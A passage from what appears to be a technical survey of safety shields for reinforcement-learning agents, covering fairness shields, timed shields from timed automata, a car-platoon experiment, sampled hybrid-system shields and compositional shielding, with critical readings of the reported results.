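| 1 | about 1 in 10 million | 17 |

Anand and colleagues prove that with any positive γ, the shielded agent meets the requirement if it starts in a state from which the requirement can be met. It does so with certainty if the template models the environment as an opponent, and with probability 1 if the template models it as random. If the template contains only live groups, the number of missed opportunities is at most the larger of 1 and (1/θ − 1) / γ. With γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05, the limit is 190 for any policy.

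With small enough values of γ and θ, the shield also has little effect on the agent's reward. For discounted rewards, this holds if the agent can meet the requirement from every state. For average rewards, the proof also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, and it covers only certain requirements, such as repeatedly returning to a place. The proofs show that suitable values exist, but with a low γ the agent may take a long time to reach its goal.

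A designer can change γ at any moment, for example to send a robot to its charger when the battery runs low. The weight λ in a performance shield is harder to change because each new value requires another computation. Templates make it easier to add a requirement during operation, since a program can combine the new template with the old one. If a motor fails permanently, the program can mark the actions that need it as unsafe.

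The main experiments used 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells. A robot trained only for average reward had to keep returning to a target area, and each run lasted 100,000 steps. Anand and colleagues compared the shield with adding randomness to the robot's policy, which also makes the robot reach the target eventually. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot reached the target much more often. Adding randomness never raised the frequency of visits above a very low level.

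Each visit took longer when the rewards were farther from the target. In 189 of the grids they were far apart, about ten steps in a 13 × 13 grid. One visit every 100 steps then takes about 20 steps there and back, or a fifth of the robot's time. In the other 194 grids, the distance was only about two steps at this size, so the same number of visits takes about 4% of its time. As expected, raising γ reduced the reward more when the target was far away.

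Anand and colleagues couldn't obtain the software for the two most similar shields, so their experiments don't compare the method with another shield. They also demonstrated it on a simulated lunar lander that had been trained to land safely anywhere, using the shield to guide it to a landing pad. The template for the lander came from a coarse grid over its continuous states, so the guarantee depends on how well the grid represents the lander's motion.

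### Fairness shields and the cost of waiting

If a requirement has a deadline, a shield can compare the penalty for intervening now with the expected penalty for waiting. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) applies this to programs that accept or reject people one at a time, such as job or loan applicants. After a fixed number of decisions, the acceptance rates of two groups may differ by at most a given limit. Each changed decision adds a penalty, and the shield meets the limit with the lowest expected total penalty.

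The calculation works backwards from the last decision. At the end, the remaining cost is 0 if the result is fair and infinite if it isn't. At each earlier step, the program compares following the recommendation with changing it, which adds a cost, and takes the option with the lower total cost for each possible next applicant. It then averages these costs, weighted by the probability of each kind of applicant. The remaining cost depends only on how many people from each group have applied and how many the shield has accepted, so the program doesn't have to check every possible sequence.

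Suppose the acceptance rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 0.1, and two of 100 decisions remain. So far, 25 of 49 applicants from group A and 20 of 49 from group B have been accepted. The next applicant is from group A, and the program recommends acceptance. If the shield allows this and the last applicant is also from group A, the final difference will be at least 26/51 − 20/49, or about 0.102, whatever the last decision is. The shield must therefore reject the current applicant. With more decisions left, it might have been better to wait.

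Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets. Without a shield, 44% of runs broke the limit on the difference in acceptance rates between groups, and 65% broke it under a stricter measure that compares only qualified applicants. No shielded run broke either limit, and computing a shield took at most about 1.5 seconds. With a limit of 0.1, the shields reduced accuracy by less than 9 percentage points under the first measure, but by more than 50 points under the second in tests on German credit data with gender as the protected attribute.

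If the estimated mix of applicants is wrong, the shield may intervene more often than necessary. The result is still fair because the calculation rules out every choice that could lead to an unfair result, even if that result is unlikely. An outdated performance shield for traffic lights does not have this protection.

Repeating the same shield every period doesn't ensure fairness over time. Suppose that in one period a company rejects all its applicants, one from group A and 49 from group B. In the next, it accepts everyone, 49 from group A and one from group B. Each period is fair on its own, but overall the company has accepted 98% of group A and 2% of group B. One solution is to compute a new shield each period, taking the earlier decisions into account. In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, this kept every run fair.

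*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) adds a long-run target. Like the shield with templates, its shield responds gradually, becoming more likely to change a decision as the current imbalance grows. Suppose a website should show two companies' advertisements equally often, but its program picks company A 65% of the time. To reach 50% in the long run, the shield must change about 23% of the choices for A, or 15% of all choices. If the 65% isn't given in advance, the shield can estimate it from past choices and still reach the target.

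In tests with 500 decisions per run, this shield finished with an average difference of 0.026 between the groups' acceptance rates, after about 25 interventions. The shield recomputed each period finished with a difference of 0.072 but intervened only about six times. It is probably the better choice for a designer who only has to keep the difference below the short-term limit of 0.15.

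## Timed shields built from timed automata

The shields described so far decide step by step and ignore how long each step takes. A fairness shield with two decisions left, for example, acts the same whether the next applicant arrives in a minute or a month. *It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) introduced timed shields to enforce requirements that depend on the time between events, and illustrated them with a light switch. Whenever the light goes on, it must stay on for at least 1 and at most 5 time units, taken here as seconds. While it is off, it must blink at least once every 3 seconds.

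Suppose a shield checks the light once a second and counts the checks at which it is on. If the light is on from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds, the shield counts one check, which appears to meet the one-second minimum, although the light was on for only 0.2 seconds. If it is on from 0.2 to 5.7 seconds, the shield counts five checks, which appears to respect the maximum, although the light was on for 5.5 seconds.

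Checking ten times a second would catch both faults but miss smaller ones. Bloem and colleagues point out that shields computed from step-based specifications therefore can't protect a real-time system against timing faults.

### The light switch as a timed automaton

A timed automaton is a finite automaton with real-valued clocks that all advance at the same rate. Its transitions can test the clocks and reset them to zero. Alur and Dill introduced the model in the early 1990s. According to *Zone-based verification of timed automata* (Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues, 2022), it has become the standard model for verifying real-time systems.

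The light switch needs two locations, ON and OFF, and one clock x, which measures the time since the light last changed. Three kinds of conditions and instructions express the timing rules:

- A guard is a condition on the clocks that must hold when the automaton takes a transition. The transition from ON to OFF has the guard x ≥ 1, so the light can't go off too early.
- A reset sets a clock to zero during a transition. Both transitions of the light switch reset x.
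- An invariant is a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays in a location. ON has the invariant x ≤ 5, and OFF has the invariant x ≤ 3.

Guards determine when an action may happen, and invariants determine when one must. If ON had no invariant, the light could stay on forever.

A state consists of a location and the value of every clock, such as (ON, x = 2.4). It changes when time passes, which raises all the clocks by the same amount, or when the automaton takes a transition. If the light stays off for 2.5 seconds and then comes on for 1.2 seconds, the states are (OFF, 0), (OFF, 2.5), (ON, 0), (ON, 1.2) and (OFF, 0).

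The specification gives ranges of permitted times, and a real switch may use only part of a range. For example, a switch that always keeps the light on for 2 to 4 seconds satisfies the 1-to-5-second rule. A system satisfies the specification if the specification permits each of the system's outputs and delays when it occurs. Bloem and colleagues require the specification to be deterministic, so that each action in a given state leads to exactly one next state.

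### Grouping states into zones

Unlike the safety game behind a classical shield, the light switch has infinitely many states because x can take any value between 0 and 5. Early proofs about timed automata divided the clock values into finitely many regions, but the number of regions grows exponentially, so practical tools use zones instead.

A zone is a set of clock values described by limits on individual clocks and on the differences between pairs of clocks. For example, the location ON together with the zone 1 ≤ x ≤ 5 covers every state in which the light may go off. Differences are useful because they stay the same until one of the clocks is reset.

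Bouyer and colleagues give the example of a zone for two clocks with x₁ ≥ 3, x₂ ≤ 5 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 4. A program stores these limits in a table with one row and one column for each clock, plus a row and column for the constant zero. The last two limits imply x₁ ≤ 9. The program finds all such implied limits with a shortest-path algorithm, in time proportional to the cube of the number of clocks. It can then apply a guard, a reset or the passage of time to the whole zone by changing entries in the table. With ten clocks, the table has 121 entries, however many states the zone contains.

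### Waiting as a move in the game

To compute a shield, the program turns the timed automaton into a timed game by dividing its actions into those that the shield controls and those that its opponent controls. Each player can act at any moment or wait. *Timed Parity Games* (2010) describes a version in which both players propose an action and a delay in every round. The proposal with the shorter delay determines the next state, so a player who waits may let the opponent move first.

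*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) illustrates this with a box on a conveyor belt. The box passes through four positions and spends between 8 and 10 seconds in each, with the environment determining the exact time. A controller has to kick the box off the belt at the fourth position. Kicking it earlier is an error, and if the controller never kicks it, the box runs off the end. The winning strategy is to wait through the first three positions and kick within 8 seconds of the box reaching the fourth, because after that it may leave at any moment.

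The winning region of a timed game contains clock values as well as locations. Suppose a camera takes a photograph 10 seconds after the start, and the light must be off by then. A second clock y measures the time since the start. Turning the light on at y = 9.5 breaks no rule at that moment, but the light then has to stay on until y = 10.5. The light went on at time y − x, so before the photograph, every state in ON with y − x > 9 is outside the winning region.

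Working backwards from these states reveals more lost states. If the light last went off at y = 6.5, it must blink by y = 9.5, but a blink that starts after y = 9 would spoil the photograph. The shield must therefore turn the light on by y = 9, when it has been off for only 2.5 seconds. Like the 93-litre limit for the water tank, this deadline isn't stated in the specification but follows from its rules combined.

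Asarin, Maler, Pnueli and Sifakis proved that an algorithm can solve timed safety games, and that the winning player needs to know only the current state. *Control and Synthesis of Non-Interferent Timed Systems* (2012) summarises two further results. If the player can win, a most permissive strategy exists, which gives the largest set of safe actions in every state. A shield needs this strategy. Deciding whether the player can win is EXPTIME-complete, so some games take exponential time to solve.

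Bloem and colleagues used UPPAAL Tiga, a program that solves timed games using zones, which it generates only as needed. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025), which describes a newer tool for a richer class of models, still lists Tiga as the program that computes shields for timed games.

### Building a timed post-shield

A timed post-shield receives the agent's actions and sends its own output to the environment. As long as the agent makes no mistakes, the output is normally a copy of the agent's action. The construction combines three automata:

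1. A monitor of the agent follows the specification using the agent's actions. It enters an error location if the agent breaks the specification.
2. A monitor of the shield is a copy of the same automaton that uses the shield's outputs instead.
3. A control component contains all the choices that the shield can make.

The shield needs two monitors because its output can differ from the agent's action. If the agent tries to turn the light off after 0.4 seconds and the shield keeps it on, the agent's monitor enters its error location while the actual light is still in ON with x = 0.4. The shield's monitor tracks the actual light.

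What the control component may do depends on the situation:

- Before a fault, it can only copy the agent's actions.
- After a fault, it can choose any action at any time. An action counts as a fault if it leads out of the winning region, even if the damage would come later.
- If the agent has made no mistake but any further delay would leave the winning region, the control component may take any action that the specification currently allows. Bloem and colleagues call this a last-chance action.

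The program combines the three automata into one timed game. Tiga then looks for a strategy that keeps the shield's monitor out of its error location. The agent's monitor may enter its own error location, because the shield must work however badly the agent behaves. The finished shield is the game with every unsafe choice removed. If several safe choices remain in a state, any of them preserves the guarantee, so the designer can pick one by some other criterion.

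The table shows how the shield handles the light switch.

| What the agent does | What the shield does |
|---|---|
| Turns the light off after 2.3 seconds | Copies the action immediately |
| Tries to turn the light off after 0.4 seconds | Keeps the light on and turns it off at some time between 1 and 5 seconds |
| Leaves the light on without acting | Turns it off at 5 seconds |
| Leaves the light off without acting | Turns it on at 3 seconds |

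The shield's output always satisfies the specification because its strategy contains no transition out of the winning region. After a fault, however, this basic shield may never return control to the agent. Guaranteeing that it does requires further assumptions about the fault.

The last two rows show an ability that many related programs lack. According to *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026), programs that enforce timed automata in continuous time can generally only delay events. Delaying helps when an action comes too early, but not when it never comes.

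### Why last-chance actions weaken the promise

A classical post-shield receives an action at every step, but a timed post-shield may receive nothing, and doing nothing is not a mistake until the deadline has passed. When the light has been on for exactly 5 seconds, the shield can't tell whether the agent is about to turn it off or has stopped working. If the shield waits any longer and the agent does nothing, the light will have been on for too long. The shield therefore has to act before the agent has done anything wrong.

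For this reason, Bloem and colleagues give a weaker guarantee than that of a classical shield. Their shield is guaranteed to leave the agent's actions unchanged only if every action is correct and the system never reaches a last-chance state. An agent that turns the light off after exactly 5 seconds obeys the specification, but the guarantee doesn't cover it. As written, the definition also excludes the rest of that run, including any later actions the agent takes in good time.

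With the light switch, the exception makes almost no difference. Only one action is possible at 5 seconds, so the shield does what a correct agent would have done. The exception matters more if the agent can choose between safe actions. Suppose a delivery drone may hover at a junction for at most 10 seconds and can then leave safely to the north or to the east. At 10 seconds, the shield may send it north just as the agent is about to choose east. An agent can avoid this by choosing slightly earlier, so in the model only agents that wait until the last moment lose their choice.

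### Building a timed pre-shield

A timed pre-shield sends the agent a list of allowed actions, which can include waiting. If waiting isn't on the list, the agent must act immediately.

This shield is simpler to build because the agent's actions go straight to the environment, so one monitor is enough. The control component has nothing to copy, so it has a single location and can take any action at any time. The program combines the two automata into a game, and Tiga computes the strategy that keeps the monitor out of its error location.

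For the light switch, the list allows the agent only to wait during the first second after the light goes on. From 1 second onwards the agent may also turn the light off, and at 5 seconds it must. While the light is off, the agent may wait or turn it on, but at 3 seconds it must turn it on.

With more clocks, the shield uses zones to work out when the list changes. Bloem and colleagues give an example with two clocks, x and y, and two actions:

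- Action a is available when 1 < x < 5 and 2 < y < 5.
- Action b is available when 4 < x < 8 and 3 < y < 6.

Suppose the clocks start at x = 2 and y = 1, and the agent waits. Both clocks advance together, and the available actions change whenever one reaches a limit.

| Time since the start | x | y | Actions on the list | May the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | none | yes |
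| 1 to 2 | 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | a | yes |
| 2 to 3 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 4 | a, b | yes |
| 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 4 to 6 | b | yes, until the end of the interval |
| Just before 5 | just under 7 | just under 6 | b | no |

At the end of each zone, the shield checks whether the agent could still act in a later zone. If so, it sends the next list. Otherwise it sends the current list again without the option to wait. Action b is no longer available at exactly 5 seconds, because y must be below 6, so there is no last moment at which the agent may take it. A real shield would therefore have to require the action slightly early. The shield also updates its list after every action by the agent or the environment, since the action may have reset a clock.

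The list contains every correct action and no wrong one, even in last-chance states. At 10 seconds, the pre-shield would list two actions for the drone's agent, leaving north now or leaving east now. However, the pre-shield can't make the agent act. If the agent is too slow or ignores the list, the drone stays at the junction and breaks the rule, whereas a post-shield would move the drone in time.

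Bloem and colleagues argue that a pre-shield preserves more of the agent's efficiency, because the agent always makes the final choice. But the agent has to be able to choose to wait.

### The car platoon of 2020

Bloem and colleagues tested timed post-shields on a platoon, a line of cars that follow each other closely. The environment drove the first car, and one agent controlled all the others. Each car had a top speed of 20 metres per second. At each time unit, it could accelerate or brake at 2 metres per second squared, or keep its speed. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also tests shields on a platoon, with the same three accelerations.

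The agent was a deep Q-network that received all the speeds and distances and chose an acceleration for each car behind the first. With ten cars, it controlled nine and had 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations of accelerations to choose from. At each step it earned between 0 and 1 point, with more for keeping the cars closer together. It received −1 if any distance fell to 5 metres or less, or reached 200 metres.

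Each car had its own shield, computed with Tiga from a model of one car following another. According to the published files, *Experiments for "It's Time to Play Safe"* (2020), the requirement given to Tiga was that the distance stay above 5 metres. It did not include the upper limit.

Each training episode started with random but safe speeds and distances, and the first car chose its accelerations at random. The episode ended after 2,000 time units or when a distance left the permitted range. Bloem and colleagues tested three agents. One trained and drove without a shield, another trained without a shield but drove with one, and the third had a shield throughout.

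| Cars | Crashes, no shield | Average time, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield in execution only | Reward, shield in training and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 1,133 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,989 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 2,000 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 1,908 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 544 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

With a shield, no car crashed and every run lasted the full 2,000 time units. Without one, the ten-car platoon crashed in about 98% of runs and the two-car platoon in about 70%. These percentages assume 1,000 simulations, the number Bloem and colleagues give in their text. They give 10,000 in the caption of their table, but only 1,000 fits the average times. With ten cars and no shield, 983 runs ended in a crash. If there had been 10,000 runs, the other 9,017 would have lasted 2,000 time units each, and the average would have been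 at least 1,803, but the reported average is 544.

The crash rate didn't rise steadily with the number of cars. Bloem and colleagues explain that training reached a different local optimum for each platoon, so some agents happened to drive more carefully than others.

Adding the shield after training raised the total reward with two, eight and ten cars, but only because the runs lasted longer. With ten cars, the reward rose from 170 to 608 as the runs became almost four times as long. Per time unit, the agent always earned more without the shield. With two cars, it earned 0.66 points without the shield and 0.46 with it. With four cars, the figures were 0.54 and 0.34, and for larger platoons they differed by about 0.01 or less.

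The experiment shows that a shield computed from a timed game can prevent crashes in a platoon. It is weaker evidence that timed shields can do more than classical ones, because the agent chose an acceleration at every time unit and never had to decide when to act. A classical shield with one step per time unit could have enforced a similar rule.

### Why shielded training earned less

Agents trained with the shield earned 22% to 44% less reward than those given it only after training. The reward during training was also considerably higher without a shield. Bloem and colleagues attribute the difference during training to the agent's willingness to take risks. The shield must keep enough distance for the worst case, in which the first car reaches full speed and then brakes until it stops. If the car behind keeps its speed for one time unit before it also brakes, the gap shrinks by 20 metres.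 At full speed, the shield therefore can't let a car keep its speed unless the gap is more than 25 metres.

An unshielded agent learns that such braking is rare. A car that randomly chooses among three accelerations has a 1 in 59,049 chance of braking ten times in a row. The agent can therefore earn more reward by driving closer and accepting an occasional crash.

This doesn't explain the difference in the final tests, where both groups drove with the shield and had to keep the same distances. The shielded training must have produced worse policies. Bloem and colleagues write that the effect needs more experiments.

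One possible cause is that shielded agents trained on fewer starting positions. The first training session recommended in the published files is 60,000 to 80,000 steps, which is only 30 to 40 shielded episodes because each always lasts 2,000 steps. An unshielded agent that often crashes early in training restarts from a new random position each time, so it may encounter more varied situations in the same number of steps.

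Chance may also have affected the results in the table, which seem to come from a single trained agent for each platoon and training method. The networks were small for the task, with 16 units in each hidden layer.

Later experiments in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) found instead that agents trained with a shield did better than agents given one after training. The experiments covered several systems, two of them industrial. The paper calls the two methods pre-shielding and post-shielding, using the terms for when the shield is added, not for its position before or after the agent. A shield added after training overrides a policy that hasn't adapted to it, which can make the policy's later choices unsuitable.

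Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, returned to the platoon, using a discretised model with ten cars. Computing a single shield for the whole platoon was infeasible. Even with three cars, the computation was less than 3% complete after 12 hours. A shield for one car took 6.5 seconds to compute, and they could use a copy for each of the nine controlled cars.

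Such a shield can't protect its car alone, because it can't stop the car behind from running into it. In the model, such a collision brings both cars to an abrupt halt, which may cause a further crash. Each shield therefore assumes that the car behind will not hit its own car. The shield of the car behind guarantees this, so together the shields keep the platoon safe.

Brorholt and colleagues also gave each car its own agent and trained them one after another, starting behind the first car, with the shields in place. They scored each 100-second run by the sum of all the distances, with lower scores being better. Random driving under the shields scored 71,871, while the trained agents scored as low as 26,435. The best policy from an unshielded algorithm scored 16,854, because its cars drove very close together and risked a crash. But the unshielded results varied widely between training runs,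 and many exceeded 100,000, mostly because of penalties for unsafe distances.

A shielded agent thus still performs somewhat worse than an unshielded agent that takes risks without suffering the consequences. But the later results suggest that the poor policies of 2020 were due more to how those agents were trained than to using a shield during training.

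## What makes timed shields hard to build

The timed post-shields in the platoon experiment prevented every crash, but nothing guaranteed that they would return control to the agent after a fault. Timed shields are also hard to build for systems whose motion can't be modeled with clocks, that have many components, or whose sensor readings arrive late.

### Returning control after a fault

Suppose the light in the light-switch example has been off for 2 seconds, and the agent mistakenly sends another command to turn it off. The agent will then turn the light on within 3 seconds if it restarted its internal clock with that command, or within 1 second if the clock kept running. The shield receives the agent's commands but can't read its clock. If the clock restarted, the agent could leave the light off for 5 seconds in total, so a shield that returned control immediately might soon have to intervene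 again.

Bloem and colleagues solve this with fault models. A fault model consists of two copies of the specification, one for the agent's behaviour before the fault and one for after it, joined by a single faulty transition. After a fault, the shield runs all its fault models in parallel and compares them with what the agent does next. It discards a model once the agent does something the model doesn't allow, including waiting too long. It returns control when all the remaining models have the same location and clock values, and these match the state of the real light.

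If the agent turns the light on 0.8 seconds after the faulty command, both models restart their clocks and are then in the same state. The real light has been off for 2.8 seconds by then, so the shield can copy the action and return control. If the agent waits 2 seconds instead, the shield can discard the model in which the clock kept running. But by then the shield has had to turn on the real light, which has been on for a second when the agent's clock starts from zero. The shield keeps control until the real light and the agent's clock match, which can happen when the agent turns the light off at a moment when the shield may do the same.

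Bloem and colleagues consider five types of fault, and a single fault may combine a wrong location with a wrong clock.

| Fault | What happens inside the agent |
|---|---|
| Go to any location | It continues from an arbitrary location, so the shield needs a model for each one |
| Go to next location | It gives a wrong output but continues from a correct successor location |
| Wrong reset | It restarts the wrong clock, or restarts a clock at the wrong time |
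| Swapped clocks | It exchanges the values of two or more clocks |
| Missing reset | It fails to restart a clock, whose value is then too high |

To build the shield, the program adds the fault models to the timed game and uses Tiga to search for a strategy that is safe and also leads to agreement after a fault. The designer can require guaranteed recovery, where the shield returns control after some finite time, or time-bounded recovery, where it does so within T time units.

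Both guarantees assume that the agent makes only one fault, that it behaves correctly before and after, and that one of the models describes the fault. If these assumptions are wrong, the shield's output stays safe, but the shield may not return control as guaranteed. Assuming a single fault is plausible for a brief hardware error but less so for a learned policy, since a neural network that misjudges a situation will probably misjudge it again.

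Sometimes recovery from a fault is impossible. In the camera example, the clock y measures the time since the start, and no transition resets it. If a fault changes the agent's copy of y, that copy will never match the shield's again.

Covering every fault of a given type can also take exponentially many models. With ten clocks, a fault could wrongly reset any of 1,023 combinations of them, or rearrange their values in more than 3.6 million ways. Every model adds its own clocks to the game, so a designer can probably cover only a few likely faults. The platoon experiment used shields without recovery guarantees, so it does not show how many models are practical.

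### Physical motion

Zones rely on all clocks advancing at the same rate, but speed and position can change at different rates. A falling ball's speed increases by 9.81 metres per second every second, and its height changes at a rate that depends on that speed.

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a bounce. No algorithm can decide, for every hybrid system, whether one state can lead to another. A safety game requires this information because it must list the states that can follow each action.

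In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt and colleagues approximate the game by simulation:

1. They divide the possible states into a grid of small cells.
2. For each cell and action, they simulate the system from evenly spaced starting points until the agent's next decision, and record the cells in which the simulations end.
3. They solve a safety game on the cells, in which the opponent picks the next cell from the recorded ones.

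One example is a bouncing ball that a player must keep moving. Every 0.1 seconds the player decides whether to hit the ball, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres high. Each bounce removes between 3% and 15% of the ball's speed. The state has two dimensions, height and speed, so four starting points per dimension give 16 simulations for each cell and action. To account for random effects, the program can vary them systematically as an extra dimension or use the worst value, which here is the largest loss of speed.

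#### Why the guarantee is statistical

The shield is safe in every state of the model if step 2 finds every cell that could follow an action, but a finite number of simulations can miss some. The game then leaves out a real danger, and the shield may allow an action that leads to it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have to test the finished shield.

They also built shields for the ball with JuliaReach, a program that calculates a set containing every state that can follow, and possibly some that can't. The table compares the two methods.

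| Method | Cell size | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 points per dimension | 0.02 | 2 minutes | unsafe run found |
| Simulation, 4 points per dimension | 0.02 | 2 minutes | no unsafe run found |
| Simulation, 4 points per dimension | 0.01 | 19 minutes | no unsafe run found |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 0.01 | 24.5 hours | no shield, because it considered the starting state unsafe |
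| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 0.01 | 41 hours | safe by construction |

Each test ran an agent that picked actions at random under the shield a million times. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues report with 99% confidence that a run is safe with a probability of at least 99.9999%. A million runs without a violation support only about 99.9995%, the figure they give for their other systems. Reaching 99.9999% would take about five million runs.

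Even a bound of 99.9995% allows more than one failure per year of continuous play, because a run with the ball lasts only two minutes. The test also covers only a random agent, which Brorholt and colleagues chose because a trained one might avoid danger by itself and hardly challenge the shield. But another agent might often steer the ball into the states where the game lacks a transition, whereas a shield from a complete game would work for any agent.

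Missing transitions can determine whether the program finds a shield. For a voltage converter with a coarse grid, it found a shield with two points per dimension but none with three or four, because the extra simulations revealed transitions that made the starting state unsafe in the game. The first shield existed only because the program had missed these transitions, yet no violation occurred in a million test runs.

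Adding a variable to the state multiplies the number of cells. For example, an industrial oil pump has to stay off for at least two seconds after it is switched off, so its shield must also record how long the pump has been off. This shield took the longest to compute, at 5 hours and 23 minutes.

#### Varying intervals and smaller tables

The 2023 method assumes that the agent acts at fixed intervals. *Uppaal Coshy*, the 2025 tool that automates it, also allows varying intervals, such as 0.05 to 0.1 seconds for the ball player. The tool samples random effects, so it may miss rare outcomes. The designer can reduce this risk by repeating each simulation, and the voltage converter tests used 20 repetitions.

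The tool also shrinks the finished shield by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions. For the ball, it reduced 1.43 million cells to 2,972 regions in under a minute, which makes the shield easier to store on a small device. None of 10,000 test runs was unsafe. At 99% confidence, these runs show that a run is safe with a probability of at least 99.95%, so this test is weaker than the one in 2023.

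Choosing better variables can help even more. When the grid used the ball's energy and speed instead of its height and speed, 1,300 cells were enough, and computing the shield took 5 seconds. The simulated ball's energy stays constant between hits and bounces, so it predicts the ball's motion better than height does.

#### Proofs for continuous states

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) describes shields for collision avoidance that use no grid. The designer writes the safety rules as logical formulas over real numbers. For example, a robot may not turn right if certain distance readings are below a threshold. Before deployment, a program proves that every possible reading leaves at least one allowed action. During operation, another program replaces each unsafe action with a safe one, optionally the one closest to the agent's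 choice.

The proof revealed problems that testing missed. With one choice of settings, the shield never ran out of allowed actions in 500 test episodes, but the proof showed that it could run out.

Two fully trained robots each collided in 3% of runs without a shield and never with one. Kim and colleagues also tested a robot whose policy received no distance readings. It collided in 78% of runs without a shield and in about 1% with the complete shield. The remaining collisions happened because the robot had too few distance sensors to detect every obstacle, and a proof about the sensor readings cannot rule out collisions with obstacles the sensors miss.

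The method assumes the robot's motion is known and deterministic. Its collision rules check only one step ahead, which is enough for a robot that can stop at once but not for a car at high speed. The corrections also don't yet run in real time, so a system with tight deadlines couldn't rely on them.

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses data to find a set of states, and actions in them, that keep the next state in the set with probability at least 1 − ε. Like the per-action limits of probabilistic shields, this doesn't bound the total risk. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026) calculate which combinations of continuous state and operating mode are safe, allowing for uncertainty in the model. Their filter can correct both the agent's choice of mode and its continuous control. They also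 compute controllers that are guaranteed to reach a goal safely.

#### Switching to a proven controller before a deadline

Proving that one simple controller is safe can be easier than finding every safe action. A Simplex architecture uses such a baseline controller as a backup for the agent. It lets the agent act while the system stays in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller provably meets the specification.

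*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) extends this to hybrid systems with deadlines. In one example, two connected water tanks must not overflow, and if the level in the right tank falls below 0.12 metres, it must reach 0.3 metres within 30 time units. The program expresses the deadline as an automaton with a clock and combines it with models of the tanks and the baseline controller. It then calculates a set that contains every state the system can reach. If this set includes no violation, the baseline controller is safe indefinitely. When the agent never added water, the baseline controller took over at the last moment it could still meet the deadline.

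This approach also avoids the problem of returning control to the agent. The program repeats its check in every control cycle and lets the agent act again as soon as it proposes an acceptable action. The program only needs to predict where that action would lead, so it doesn't have to know the agent's internal clocks.

The calculated set usually includes states that the system can't reach, so at first the program can prove safety only for a small region and may switch to the baseline controller unnecessarily. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore enlarge the region during operation. When the agent proposes an action that leads outside the region, the program checks whether the baseline controller would be safe from there. If not, the program can search for a short sequence of actions that leads back into the region and add it to the baseline controller.

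Maderbacher and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car that had to stay on the track and leave the curb within 2 time units of touching it. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, each extension took less than a second, and a check without an extension took about 10 milliseconds. Most extensions happened in the first lap, and later laps needed around 40 each. Repairing a very limited baseline controller was much slower. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 hours on another, so they recommend making such repairs in a simulator before deployment.

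Unlike the sampled shields, this method gives a proof, but for a simplified car that changes speed instantly and has 36 possible headings. The method also needs a baseline controller to start from, and it blocks any action that this controller can't recover from, even if a different controller could.

### Systems with many components

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, a single shield for the whole platoon of cars was infeasible because each additional car adds a speed and a distance to the model, which multiplies the number of states. Brorholt and colleagues could compare a single shield with their separate shields only on a smaller problem, with three cars and a maximum distance of 50 metres instead of 200. The single shield took 78 minutes to compute, and the separate ones took 3 seconds.

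Each car's shield relies on the shield of the car behind to prevent a collision between them. Such assumptions can fail if they are circular. If two cars approach a crossing and each car's shield relies on the other car to stop, both may fail to brake.

Brorholt and colleagues therefore put the agents in a fixed order. Each shield may rely only on guarantees from agents earlier in the order. In the platoon, the order starts with the last car, whose shield assumes nothing about the others, and runs forward to the front. They prove that these shields keep the whole system safe as long as they allow at least one joint action in every state. The shields don't have to communicate during operation.

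Their other test was a simulated chemical plant with ten production units that supply each other and two consumers. No unit's tank may reach 50 litres, and the two units that supply the consumers must never run empty. One of these two can't avoid running empty on its own, because demand may exceed what its outside supplier delivers. Brorholt and colleagues solved this by imposing a stricter requirement that no unit ever run empty. The first three units can guarantee this without help, and the others rely on the units that supply them.

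Computing all the shields for the plant took less than a second. The agents then learned one after another, starting with those closest to the consumers, and reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single shielded policy for the whole plant and 291 for the best unshielded agents. Separate shields thus also made learning easier, at least where influence between agents runs in one direction.

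The designer has to find suitable guarantees by hand. This was fairly easy in both examples, but may be harder in a system without a natural order. The overall guarantee holds only if every agent has a working shield, so a single unshielded car in the platoon could cause a crash. Separate shields may also be stricter than a shared one, because a shared shield can coordinate the agents' actions. Both models use fixed time steps, of 1 second for the cars and 0.5 seconds for the plant, and Brorholt and colleagues leave continuous systems to future work.

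A shield can also be divided into parts, one for each area of the environment. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does this for agents that can't observe their exact state. If an agent could be in either of two areas, it may take only actions that both areas' shields allow. In one small test, this reduced the number of states from 37 to 26 but took 2 seconds instead of 1, so dividing a small problem may not be worthwhile.

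### Information that arrives late

Even with good sensors, a shield may not have access to the current state, because collecting, transmitting and processing data take time. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) compute shields that keep the agent safe under any delay up to a fixed number of steps, δ.

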